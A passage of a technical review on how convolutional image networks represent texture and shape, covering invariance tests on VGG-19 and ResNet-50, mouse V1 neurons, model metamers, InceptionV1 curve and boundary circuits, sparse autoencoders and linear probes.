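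The weight λ controls how strongly the search penalizes similarity between the images. At λ = 0 the images can be identical, while a very large λ makes them different but lowers the unit's response. Cadena and colleagues tried a series of values, each double the last, and for each unit kept the largest λ at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. They chose 90% by looking at the images and the curves, so it is a reasonable convention with no deeper justification. For the simulated complex cell they used 80%, and the six patches spread evenly over all phases.

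### Texture detectors and shape detectors in VGG-19

Cadena and colleagues expected to find complex-cell behaviour around conv3_1, because in their earlier work that part of VGG-19 had best predicted the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys. For all 256 channels in conv3_1, the smallest distance between images could at least double before the average activation fell below the threshold, and for some channels it could grow a hundredfold. It grew much less in a network with the same architecture and random weights, so the tolerance comes from training.

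The hundredfold increase is less dramatic than it sounds because it is measured relative to the set at λ = 0. If two of the searches at λ = 0 end at nearly the same image, the starting distance is close to zero, and even moderate variety produces an enormous ratio. The difference between trained and random weights is better evidence, since the same calculation applies to both networks.

The images varied in two characteristic ways. One conv3_1 unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background. The grid lines could lie anywhere and run in any direction, and the background could be any colour, but the spacing had to stay about the same. Cadena and colleagues call such units texture detectors. Another unit responded to a circle in the lower half of its receptive field. The circle could change colour and grow or shrink somewhat, but it had to stay there. They call such units shape detectors.

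To measure shift invariance, researchers synthesised an image twice as wide as the receptive field and optimised it so that every possible crop would excite the unit. The shift invariance index is the average activation from these crops divided by the average activation from the six varied images. For the grid unit, nearly any crop excites it as much as an image made to do so. For the circle unit, no large image can place a circle in the lower half of every crop, so the index is low.

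Cadena and colleagues measured deformation with the linear combination index. For each of the fifteen possible pairs of the six images, they averaged the two images pixel by pixel, restored the contrast, and measured the unit's response to the blend. The index is the average activation from the blends divided by the average activation from the originals.

A detector for the top left corner of a square, built from two complex cells, shows why a blend of two preferred images should also be a preferred image. One cell responds to a horizontal edge near the top of the receptive field and the other to a vertical edge near the left side. Because a complex cell responds at any phase, each edge can slide a little, making the corner slightly taller, wider or narrower. Averaging two such corners adds sets of stripes with the same orientation and width, which produces stripes at an intermediate phase,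 so the blend is another corner that the detector responds to. Averaging two grids at different angles instead produces a tangle of lines, and the grid unit's response drops.

| Unit | When the whole pattern shifts | When two preferred images are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | response falls | stays high, because the two images are nearly the same |
| Complex cell | stays high | stays high, unless the two phases cancel |
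| Texture detector (grid) | stays high | falls |
| Shape detector (circle, corner) | falls | stays high |

A complex cell does well on both tests, so a unit can score high on both indices. But across the units of VGG-19 the two indices are anticorrelated, most clearly in the third block. Units that respond to a pattern wherever it appears tend to respond poorly to blends. This anticorrelation is the evidence for the continuum from texture detectors to shape detectors. Within the third block, shift invariance also declines from the earlier layers to the later ones.

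Both tests have limits that affect how to interpret the labels. The simple cell in the table passes the blending test even though it tolerates no deformation, so a high score is informative only if the six images really differ. The shift test moves the whole pattern, which is a milder change than rearranging its elements. A unit that responded only to bricks in perfectly regular rows would pass, because the rows stay regular when the wall is shifted, but its response would drop sharply if the bricks were shuffled. Some of Cadena and colleagues' texture detectors may therefore depend on a strict, repeating arrangement.

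### ResNet-50 and the limit of 48 pixels

Cadena and colleagues repeated the analysis on the early layers of ResNet-50, whose receptive fields are about as large as those they had studied in VGG-19. On average, each unit's preferred images varied less than in VGG-19. Almost no unit passed the shift test, because crops from the large optimised image looked quite unlike the images made for the unit individually. Blends of two preferred images still excited the units strongly, which Cadena and colleagues take as a sign of widespread tolerance to local deformation. However, blends of similar preferred images will always excite a unit strongly, which may explain part of this result.

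Both networks learned from ImageNet and classify it about equally well, so a CNN can recognise objects without developing separate texture and shape detectors. Cadena and colleagues suggest that the missing texture detectors could explain why VGG features work better than ResNet features for synthesis with Gram matrices. This is plausible but can't fully explain the difference. The random filters of Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues behave like simple cells and still produce convincing textures, because summing over positions makes up for the units' sensitivity to position. ResNet-50's final averaging has the same effect, so the network can recognise a texture without any unit that responds to it at every position. For small patterns, this supports the view that the same position-sensitive units help represent both textures and shapes.

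These findings don't apply directly to large patterns, because even conv3_4, the last VGG-19 layer in the analysis, has a receptive field of only 48 pixels. That is large enough for a grid, a curve or perhaps an eye. In a close-up of a giraffe, it covers part of one patch and some of the border. Testing whether a unit tolerates a rearrangement of the whole coat would require studying later layers.

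### Neurons that combine a texture with a fixed pattern

A score in the middle of the continuum is ambiguous. The unit might tolerate small shifts everywhere in its receptive field, or it might tolerate any shift in one part and none in another. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports many neurons of the second kind in mouse V1.

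A gradient search can't be run through a living neuron, so the researchers searched models of the neurons instead. First they showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight they trained CNNs to predict each neuron's response, then searched those models for images with a method adapted from Cadena and colleagues. They generated twenty images per neuron instead of six, with a threshold of 85% for each one. The next day they showed the images to the same neurons.

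The neurons' real responses to the varied images averaged 75% of their response to the best image, below the predicted 85%. As a control, Ding and colleagues made images that were closer to the best image, pixel for pixel, than the varied images were, but that differed from it in random directions. These evoked only 55% as much activity as the varied images. The neurons tolerate large changes of particular kinds much better than smaller changes of other kinds.

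Some neurons behaved like simple cells, a few like complex cells, and some like the texture detectors in VGG-19. In many others, one part of the receptive field responded to any crop of a certain texture, and the other part responded only to one fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. In their tests, images that filled the whole receptive field with crops of a single texture evoked 31% of the response to the varied images, while images with texture crops in one part and the fixed pattern in the other evoked 86%. The response fell to 74% when they replaced the texture with another neuron's, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs, so the contents of both parts mattered.

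In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues propose that such neurons help find the borders of objects, where a finely patterned surface often meets a smoother background. They note that these neurons resemble CNN units that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

Ding and colleagues also used a mapped piece of mouse cortex to study where the tolerance comes from. In 706 pairs of connected neurons, the receiving neuron had more varied preferred images than the sending one, as Hubel and Wiesel's pooling model predicts. The difference was only slightly larger than in nearby unconnected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on their index), and there were only 19 sending neurons.

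Cadena and colleagues had applied their method to a network that predicts V1 responses in monkeys, and reported only the two classic types, simple and complex. They could have missed a bipartite group, because their analysis was a brief demonstration with no test on the neurons themselves, but mice and monkeys may also differ. Nobody has yet run the bipartite test on the units of an image classifier. If VGG-19 has bipartite units, some of the units in the middle of its continuum would detect texture in one part of their small receptive field and shape in another.

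### Units with access to the whole image

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, studied tolerance at the other end of a network, in the ResNet-50 units that give the score for each class, such as "cup". Starting from an image that strongly excites a unit, they searched for new images that keep the unit's activation as close as possible to its original value while moving the activations in an earlier layer as far as possible from their original values. The search keeps the images that can't get better on one of these goals without getting worse on the other. It varies the 4,096 input numbers of an image generator by trial and selection, so it needs only the units' responses, not the network's weights.

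The choice of earlier layer determines which kind of tolerance the search reveals. Most of the analysis concerns 77 class units in a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, that is, on images with small changes designed to cause errors.

| Where the search maximises the difference | What mostly changes in the images |
|---|---|
| Pixels | brightness and contrast |
| A middle layer | texture and colour |
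| A late layer | pose, viewpoint or number of objects |

The descriptions in the right-hand column are informal, but the differences between layers are real. A simple classifier could use an image's pixels to identify the layer that produced it, with over 80% accuracy for this network and almost perfect accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50. Guessing would give 33% in both cases.

Changing the pixels as much as possible lowered the unit's activation by 34% on average. This is a much looser criterion than Cadena and colleagues' 90%, so the two sets of results don't measure the same degree of tolerance. But the images did change a great deal, with an average distance from the original of 271, on a scale where an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart. The most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size changed the pixels less and reduced the activation more.

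The middle row shows that class units keep responding when the texture changes, but they don't necessarily depend on shape. A class unit has to respond to every appearance of its class, and cups, unlike leopards, have many different surfaces. A "cup" unit that stays active across many surfaces could still be responding to many texture features, each sufficient by itself. Tausani and colleagues also generated images for units in intermediate convolutional layers, but they did not sort those units into texture and shape detectors, so their study doesn't show what lies between VGG-19's small patches and the final label.

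Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, came closer to testing texture, using the last layer before ResNet-50's classifier. They trained a generator that takes the layer's activations and a set of random numbers, which fill in whatever the layer has discarded. Images generated from the same activations differ only because of the random numbers, so whatever they share comes from the layer.

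Given an ordinary network's final features for a patch of an animal's texture, Rombach and colleagues' generator produced images of the right kind of animal. The texture alone had therefore left enough information in those features to identify the class. When they altered the textures but kept the shapes, the generator no longer produced the right animal. For a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures, the generated images followed the shape instead. They show this with example images and give no measurements. The generator is also designed to produce only images like those in its training set, so it would have produced a picture of an animal even from a layer that represented fur with no animal around it.

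### Images that match an entire layer

Restricting the search to natural-looking images makes the results easier to interpret, but it may hide much of the variation that leaves a network's response unchanged. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) therefore left out this restriction in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activations as a given photograph in every unit of a chosen layer. Researchers had already reconstructed images from the activations of CNN layers, notably in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). Feather and colleagues added a systematic test of whether people can recognise the reconstructed images.

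Researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a layer's activations matched those for a photograph, often with a correlation close to 1. They kept the resulting image, called a metamer, only if the network also gave it the same label as the photograph. People then sorted the metamers into sixteen categories. This was easy for early layers because their metamers closely resembled the photographs. People's accuracy declined from layer to layer in all ten standard networks in the main experiments, and for the last layers it was close to chance. Many of those late metamers looked like noise.

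A preference for texture does not explain why people struggle to recognise the metamers. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on images with altered textures, and people found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise. The same kind of training had made Rombach and colleagues' generator follow shape. The two findings are compatible because such training can change which natural-looking images a network treats alike while leaving its response to noise-like images largely unchanged. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, though never as recognisable as photographs. Penalising rough, speckled images during the search also made an ordinary network's metamers more recognisable, but by less.

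Matching a whole layer is a stricter condition than exciting one unit. If a noise-like image reproduces the activations of a late layer, every unit in that layer responds to it about as strongly as to the original photograph, including any unit that a search among natural-looking images would label a detector for whole teapots. Cadena and colleagues' model of natural photographs and the generators in the two later studies all steer the search away from such noise-like images. The tolerance these studies found for shifts, deformations, surfaces and poses is real, but describing it, or calling the unit a "texture detector" or "shape detector", covers only part of what excites the unit. The rest seems to vary from one network to the next, since other networks mostly failed to recognise the late metamers of a standard ResNet-50.

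## How networks assemble curves, boundaries, patterns and parts

Images that excite a unit show what it responds to but not how the network produces that response, which the weights between layers can help explain. A unit that responds to the arrangement of a teapot's parts needs weights that vary with position, so that a spout on the left affects it differently from a spout on the right. A unit that responds to fur can have much the same weights at every position.

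Researchers have traced weights in the most detail in InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN trained on ImageNet. It begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, conv2d0 to conv2d2, followed by nine "mixed" layers, mixed3a to mixed5b. Each mixed layer runs filters of several sizes, including 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5, in parallel branches and stacks their output maps.

### From edges to objects

Feature visualization usually means generating an image that activates a unit or channel as strongly as possible. An unrestricted search for such an image often produces something like noise, so researchers shift the image slightly between search steps or restrict how it can vary.

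In 2017 Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert applied this method to InceptionV1 and summarised the results as a progression through the layers. The field widths in the table come from the receptive-field rule, using the widest filter in each layer.

| Layer | What the images mostly show | Theoretical receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | edges | 7 |
| mixed3a | textures | 59 |
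| mixed4a | patterns | 171 |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | parts | 235, 299 |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | objects | 363, 427 |

The input is 224 pixels wide, so a mixed4a pattern could cover three quarters of the image's width. Parts appear in the next layer.

A later hand-sorting of all 1,056 channels in the first five layers found small textures and small shapes in the same layers, so the network does not finish with texture before it starts on shape. In conv2d2, about a quarter of the channels respond to lines, and others respond to tiny curves, corners, hatching, and other fine and coarse textures. Mixed3b has channels for spirals, boundaries and eyes, but also for fur. The sorting was informal, and many channels got only a few minutes' attention, but there is little doubt about this overlap.

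Whole-channel images may also exaggerate the "textures" and "patterns" stages because, as Cadena and colleagues pointed out, they tend to turn a fixed arrangement into a repeating pattern. A mixed4a channel whose image looks like a repeating pattern could therefore contain units that each require a fixed arrangement.

### Lines along an arc

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, ten channels in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each channel responds most strongly to a different orientation.

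The first layer detects edges. Later layers combine edges into lines and lines into small curves. A curve detector in mixed3b then takes input from the line and curve detectors in mixed3a. For each of these earlier channels, it has a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each position the filter covers. When the earlier channel responds to a similar orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. Short pieces of curve therefore increase the detector's response when they run in the right direction at each point along that arc. Pieces that bend the opposite way are given negative weights and reduce the response.

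A simplified version has three positions (left, middle and right) and three kinds of line (rising, flat and falling). An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat one in the middle and a falling one on the right. Suppose a curve unit gives each of these lines a weight of 1 in that position, gives −1 to a falling line on the left or a rising line on the right, and gives 0 to everything else. A pattern unit gives every kind of line a weight of 1 at every position.

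| Lines at left, middle, right | Curve unit | Pattern unit |
|---|---|---|
| Arch: rising, flat, falling | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Upside-down arch: falling, flat, rising | −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, cut off to 0 | 3 |
| Shuffled: flat, rising, falling | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 3 |

Both units receive the same inputs. The pattern unit's weights are the same at every position, so shuffling the lines doesn't change its response. The curve unit's weights, however, depend on where each line is.

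Real pattern detectors can be less uniform than this. Some mixed3b channels respond to fur that parts, like the hair on a person's head. Their weights combine simpler fur detectors to respond to strands that converge in a particular way. These channels therefore depend on the layout of the strands, even though most people would call fur a texture.

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the curve channels do what their weights suggest, concentrating on one channel, mixed3b:379. Drawings of a suitable curve raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the curve's colour, brightness or texture made little difference. The channel also responded partially to straight edges and angles, as one would expect if it adds up evidence along an arc.

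Results on photographs were less clear. The channel was active in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations were weak. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the activations. From these labels, he and his colleagues estimated that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total activation. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and they did find subtle curves in many crops that he had labelled as unrelated. But the remaining 45% is a large share, and the estimate relies on one person's labels for one channel. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the response by several standard deviations. It seems fair to call the channel a curve detector if that doesn't imply that it detects curves reliably.

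### Writing the weights by hand

If the account of the curve detectors is right, it should be possible to build one without copying the trained weights. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tried this by setting a network's weights by hand, following the sequence from edges to lines to curves. Its units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as InceptionV1's do.

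The circuit involves around 50,000 weights, but the same arrangement recurs in rotated copies, which cuts the number of things to work out about fiftyfold. Choosing that many weights from a short description produced a working curve detector, which is much stronger evidence for the description than a plausible interpretation of a diagram. The result shows that the described arrangement is enough to detect curves, but InceptionV1 may also use other mechanisms. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

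The hand-written version handles variation in colour and texture less well than the original. Its geometry is right, so it must leave out something else that gives the original its tolerance. Texture units are a likely source, since shape units in the early layers of InceptionV1 draw on increasingly sophisticated texture units from one layer to the next. A detector may need information about texture to recognise a curve regardless of its texture.

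### Texture as evidence of a boundary

Boundary detectors use changes in texture to find the edges of objects. For example, a hummingbird in sharp focus has finely detailed feathers, while the background is blurred. Even if the two have the same average colour, the change from fine detail to smoothness shows where the bird ends.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen channels in mixed3a that respond where fine detail (high frequency) meets smooth or coarse variation (low frequency). Each channel prefers the fine detail on a particular side, and together they cover all directions. They aren't boundary detectors yet, because they also respond where detail changes within one object, such as between the brushed metal of a music player and its shiny screen.

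The researchers separated these channels' incoming weights into two parts, one showing which earlier channels contribute and the other showing where. The strongest contributors formed two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, largely regardless of the texture's orientation. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. For a detector that responds most strongly to fine detail on the left, the fine-texture group excites it from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the coarse-texture group does the reverse.

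The next layer, mixed3b, combines these detectors with other evidence. One channel that responds to vertical boundaries, mixed3b:345, has positive weights for high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line, whichever side has the fine detail. It also takes input from edges, colour contrasts and places where lines end. Among the twenty mixed3b channels with the largest overall weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. Negative weights reduce the response when fine detail meets smoothness in the wrong place, because the object probably doesn't continue there.

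The network thus discards the exact layout of each small texture, then uses the textures' relative positions to find a shape. This fits the first of the three candidate answers, that the same units help represent both textures and shapes. The high-low frequency detectors also feed at least one pattern detector and one texture detector in mixed3b, so they aren't used only for shape. To show that both kinds of recognition depend on these detectors, researchers would still need to disable them and measure the effect on each.

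AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50 have detectors similar to InceptionV1's, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Ding and colleagues compared these detectors with the two-part neurons in mouse cortex. InceptionV1's mixed4a layer has larger versions, which suggests that the network repeats the construction at a larger scale, but the detailed analysis of the weights concerns the smaller ones.

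### Dog heads with the parts in place

A dog's head is harder to represent than a curve because its parts differ from one another and it can face left or right. Over a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so representing heads in detail should help a network classify the images. Olah and colleagues traced one dog-head circuit through four layers of InceptionV1.

The circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each of three successive layers, units in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Within each pathway, the weights depend on position. A unit for a head with a neck, for example, has positive weights for the head only on the side where the head should be. Units at the end of the circuit take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing in either direction.

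A much simpler circuit could have combined eyes, fur and snout with similar weights at every position and responded to what Olah and colleagues call a "jumble" of them. Its weights would be those of a pattern detector, with parts of a dog in place of lines. It would respond whichever way the head faced, but also when the snout was above the eyes. The actual circuit joins two arrangements that it has already detected separately, so it tolerates a change in the head's direction without necessarily tolerating a misplaced snout.

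This is the best evidence from the weights that a CNN can represent a fairly large shape by the arrangement of its parts. A car detector in mixed4c similarly has positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its window and for car windows at the top. But neither example shows how the network would treat a scrambled object. More direct connections carry information about eyes, fur and other parts to the later dog-head units, bypassing the left and right pathways, so a jumbled head might still excite them. Olah and colleagues proposed testing their explanation by editing the weights but left this for later work.

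### Labels that say too little

Tracing weights takes a long time, and a network has thousands of channels. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which labels channels automatically. It uses images in which people have marked objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. For each channel, it compares the region where the channel is most active with the marked regions and assigns the label with the greatest overlap, if that overlap is large enough. In AlexNet, most labels in the first two convolutional layers are colours and textures, and labels for parts and objects become more common by the fifth. This broadly matches the progression seen in feature visualization.

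However, overlap is weak evidence that a channel detects how parts are arranged. A channel that responds to fur will often be active on dogs, and may overlap with the marked region for "dog" about as well as a channel that responds to a dog's whole body. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. Counts based on overlap don't distinguish them reliably either. One mixed3b channel in InceptionV1 correlates best with cats, but closer inspection suggests that it responds to whiskers pointing left. Other channels in that layer look like ordinary curve or boundary detectors but correlate weakly with objects that such an early layer probably can't recognise.

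Feature visualization can fail more severely. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualizations are unrelated to their normal behaviour. In one design, a small added classifier distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images generated during visualization. The unit responds normally to photographs, but a different filter takes over for synthetic images, so the visualization shows whatever picture the designer has chosen, such as the Mona Lisa. Applying this design to a whole layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second design gave all 512 channels of a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical visualizations without reducing accuracy.

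The studies of textures and shapes used unmodified networks, so the more relevant experiment is the one Geirhos and colleagues ran on an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations caused by photographs of a class with those caused by the image generated for the same class. If the network processed a crocodile photograph and a generated crocodile in the same way, the two images should activate similar units in every layer. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs and generated images were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes.

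That result concerns images generated for the final class units, so it doesn't directly show that a visualization of a mixed3b channel is misleading. The claims about curve detectors are also better supported than most, because the detectors passed tests with photographs and drawings, and a hand-written circuit reproduced much of their behaviour. The "patterns" of mixed4a have no comparable support.

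ResNet-50 has 156 channels that remain inactive on the entire ImageNet training set and so have no role to describe, yet the images generated for them look as meaningful as any others. InceptionV1 has no such channels. What an active channel does depends partly on which later units use its output, and neither its visualization nor its Network Dissection label shows this. For example, a texture channel that feeds a high-low frequency detector helps to find boundaries, regardless of its label.

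### One unit, several features

Many channels represent more than one thing, although naming a channel also assumes that it represents only one. In InceptionV1, mixed4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and its visualization contains all three, with no sign of a shared property. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic.

The car detector in InceptionV1 provides a clue to why some channels respond to unrelated things. The network detects cars with a dedicated channel in layer mixed4c, then spreads that information in the next layer over several channels that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell them apart from the combination of active channels. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer represent more features than it has channels.

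Weights are harder to interpret when features share units. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) trained tiny networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With twelve hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, the inputs had to share units, and an input could both excite and inhibit an unrelated output. The inhibition cancelled the unwanted excitation. A negative weight into a curve detector might therefore inhibit it when a line bends the wrong way, or might only correct for interference from an unrelated feature. For mixed3b:379, Hamblin and colleagues did find images in which a suitable curve excited the channel in one place while an opposing curve inhibited it in another, as the circuit account predicts. In other images, excitation and inhibition came from the same place and were harder to explain.

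Sparse autoencoders are a way to separate features that share channels. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input, and a sparse one must do so using only a few of its many internal features at a time. For a CNN, the input **x** is usually the list of all channel activations at one position in a layer. The autoencoder approximates it as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is a direction that combines channels in fixed proportions, and *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is. Most of the *f*ᵢ are zero for any given input.

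*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied this method to the network's five early layers. The ten known curve channels leave gaps between their preferred orientations, and the autoencoder found more curve features that fill several of these gaps. InceptionV1 therefore represents more curves than researchers had found by searching its individual channels. Another channel responds to two curves with very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a remaining double-curve feature. The double-curve feature weakened when Gorton required more sparsity, which suggests that it was an artifact of the method.

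The most relevant example for texture and shape is mixed3b:376, one of the boundary detectors that takes input from high-low frequency detectors. This channel prefers boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton's autoencoder separated it into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. Someone counting channels would put mixed3b:376 in a single category, while someone counting features would find two boundary detectors, only one of which requires a particular texture. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives only examples, so the proportion of channels that would split like this is unknown.

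The extra structure also appears with methods other than autoencoders and in networks other than InceptionV1. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped activations from an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and treated the centre of each group as a direction. The images that most excited such a direction resembled one another more than the images that most excited a single channel did. The improvement was largest when they measured resemblance by colour. They averaged each channel over all positions before grouping, so the method favours properties that don't depend on layout.

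Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the network's middle layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, allowing only 32 features to be active at once. Colour features in mixed4d drew heavily on the 1×1 branch. The 5×5 branches contributed strongly to complex geometric shapes in mixed4a, to animals in particular positions or facing a particular way in mixed4b and mixed4c, and to particular kinds of animal in the layers after that. This division makes sense because a 5×5 filter, unlike a 1×1 filter, can compare neighbouring positions. It is far from complete, though. One animal feature in mixed4c drew about 40% of its strength from the 5×5 branch, well above the branch's one-eighth share of the layer's channels, but most of its strength still came from other branches.

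Bozoukov gives examples of features but does not count textures and shapes. The same is true of *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), a small student project on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent CNN. Sharma trained the network to recognise 70 families of aircraft and decomposed its last stage into 8,192 sparse features. Judging by the image patches that activated them most strongly, some features matched landing gear, cockpits or the struts between a biplane's wings. Several features were mixed. For example, one responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737 and, to a lesser extent, to its engines.

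One of Sharma's features responded to the cabin windows of airliners. A row of windows is both a part of an aircraft and a repeating pattern, and the patches that excite the feature can't show which of the two it represents. Sparse features are purer than channels in many of these examples, but we can't tell from a feature's purity how much rearrangement it tolerates. Testing that would require moving the windows out of line and measuring the feature's response again.

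## What can be read out of each layer, and how much computation it takes

A layer can also hold information that isn't obvious from any single channel or sparse feature. For example, the outline of a teapot might show up only in the combined activity of two hundred channels, each of which also responds to other things. Researchers look for such information by training a second, much simpler classifier on the layer's activations and testing what it can recognise.

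### Linear probes

The usual choice is a linear probe. The network's own weights stay frozen, and the probe, like the linear classifier at the end of ResNet-50, learns one weight for each activation *a*ᵢ and each class *k*:

score for class *k* = *b*ₖ + Σᵢ *w*ₖᵢ *a*ᵢ

Researchers keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one could do much of the recognition itself. A CNN trained on raw pixels can recognise teapots, but that doesn't show that the pixels already represent teapots in a usable form. Researchers also test the probe on new images, because a probe with more inputs than training examples can fit its training labels perfectly without learning anything that applies to other images.

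A successful probe shows that the information is in the layer and is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one channel in ResNet-50's last layer were active only for teapot outlines, but the network's own classifier gave that channel a weight of zero for every class. A probe trained to recognise teapot outlines would succeed by giving the channel a large weight, but removing the channel would not change any of the network's labels. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing, because extracting it may take more than a weighted sum.

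### Shape and texture in AlexNet and ResNet-50

Hermann and colleagues trained probes on 1,200 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. One probe classified the shape and another the texture. Each chose among sixteen classes, so random guessing would give 6.25% accuracy.

In every convolutional layer of AlexNet, probes decoded shape more accurately than texture. The reported accuracies of 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture are probably from the end of the convolutional layers, since texture accuracy rose toward that point. In ResNet-50, probes decoded texture more accurately than shape just before global average pooling, with accuracies of 80.9% and 66.2%.

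Both networks lose shape information after that. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, accuracy for shape fell while accuracy for texture rose. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell after global average pooling, which discards position by averaging each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions, reducing 100,352 activations to 2,048. Some of that drop may simply come from having fewer activations to decode from. AlexNet's fully connected layers, like VGG-19's, could keep the spatial arrangement, but after training on ImageNet they apparently don't keep all of it.

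The same ResNet-50's label matched the shape for only 15.7% of the images and the texture for 44.9%. The comparison with the probe isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on cue-conflict images with sixteen classes, while the network was trained on ordinary photographs with 1,000 classes. Still, much of the shape information that the probe can read out seems to have little influence on the label.

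A test without any trained probe suggests one reason. Hermann and colleagues classified each image by the images with the most similar activations. Using the last layer before the classifier in another version of ResNet-50, the result matched the texture but not the shape for 60.5% of the images, and the shape but not the texture for 4.3%. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, the two figures were almost equal, at 12.6% and 10.2%. The distance between two activation patterns depends on every difference between them, whereas a probe can pick out a small, consistent difference and ignore the rest. A probe may therefore be able to read shape from ResNet-50 even though shape accounts for little of the difference between activation patterns.

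The gap between shape and texture at any one layer is hard to interpret. Each shape class came from ten source pictures and each texture class from three. One picture per class was held out for testing, so the probe could learn each shape from nine pictures but each texture from only two. The textures may also be hard to identify in general, since people instructed to name them were right only 14.2% of the time. Changes from one layer to the next are more reliable because the images stay the same.

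### How many neurons follow each factor

A probe can succeed whether the information occupies ten channels or a thousand. *Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of each layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. It defines shape as an object's two-dimensional silhouette, regardless of the object's class.

They took photographs that each contain one object and redrew every photograph in five textures. Two versions of the same photograph in different textures make a shape pair, since only the shape is the same. Photographs of two different kinds of object in the same texture make a texture pair. A neuron that encodes shape should respond strongly to both images in a shape pair or weakly to both. The estimate then takes four steps:

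1. For each neuron, compute the correlation between its responses to the first and second images across many shape pairs, and do the same for the texture pairs.
2. Add up the correlations over all neurons in the layer, which gives a shape score and a texture score.
3. Set a third score equal to the number of neurons, to stand for everything else, such as colour and lighting.
4. Turn the three scores into shares of the layer with a softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.

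The correlation ρ substitutes for mutual information, which measures how much one response reveals about the other but is hard to estimate directly. If the responses are Gaussian, the mutual information is at least −½ log(1 − ρ²).

For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the shares were:

| Layer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 17.0% | 35.0% |
| conv2 | 20.7% | 27.2% |
| conv3 | 20.6% | 27.0% |
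| conv4 | 21.2% | 25.8% |
| conv5 | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| last pooling layer | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| first fully connected layer | 18.8% | 28.7% |
| second fully connected layer | 18.0% | 30.6% |

Like the probes, the last rows show shape peaking at the end of the convolutional layers and declining in the fully connected ones, where texture recovers. Earlier in the network, texture's share falls from layer to layer while the probes decode texture increasingly well. These trends are compatible because the two methods measure different things. Almost any change of texture alters the edges and colours that conv1 detects, so its neurons follow texture closely, but recognising that a new picture shows the same class of texture takes more processing.

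The percentages don't measure the share of neurons that encode each factor. For the softmax to produce these values, the scores must be on a per-neuron scale, presumably one where the third score is 1 and the other two are average correlations. On that scale, a layer whose neurons encoded neither factor would get 1/(*e* + 1 + 1), or 21%, for shape and the same for texture. If every neuron encoded texture perfectly and shape not at all, shape would still get about 16% and texture 42%. The 17.0% for conv1 is therefore close to what the method would report for a layer with no shape neurons. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute numbers depend on the third score and the softmax, and they rely on comparisons between layers and networks.

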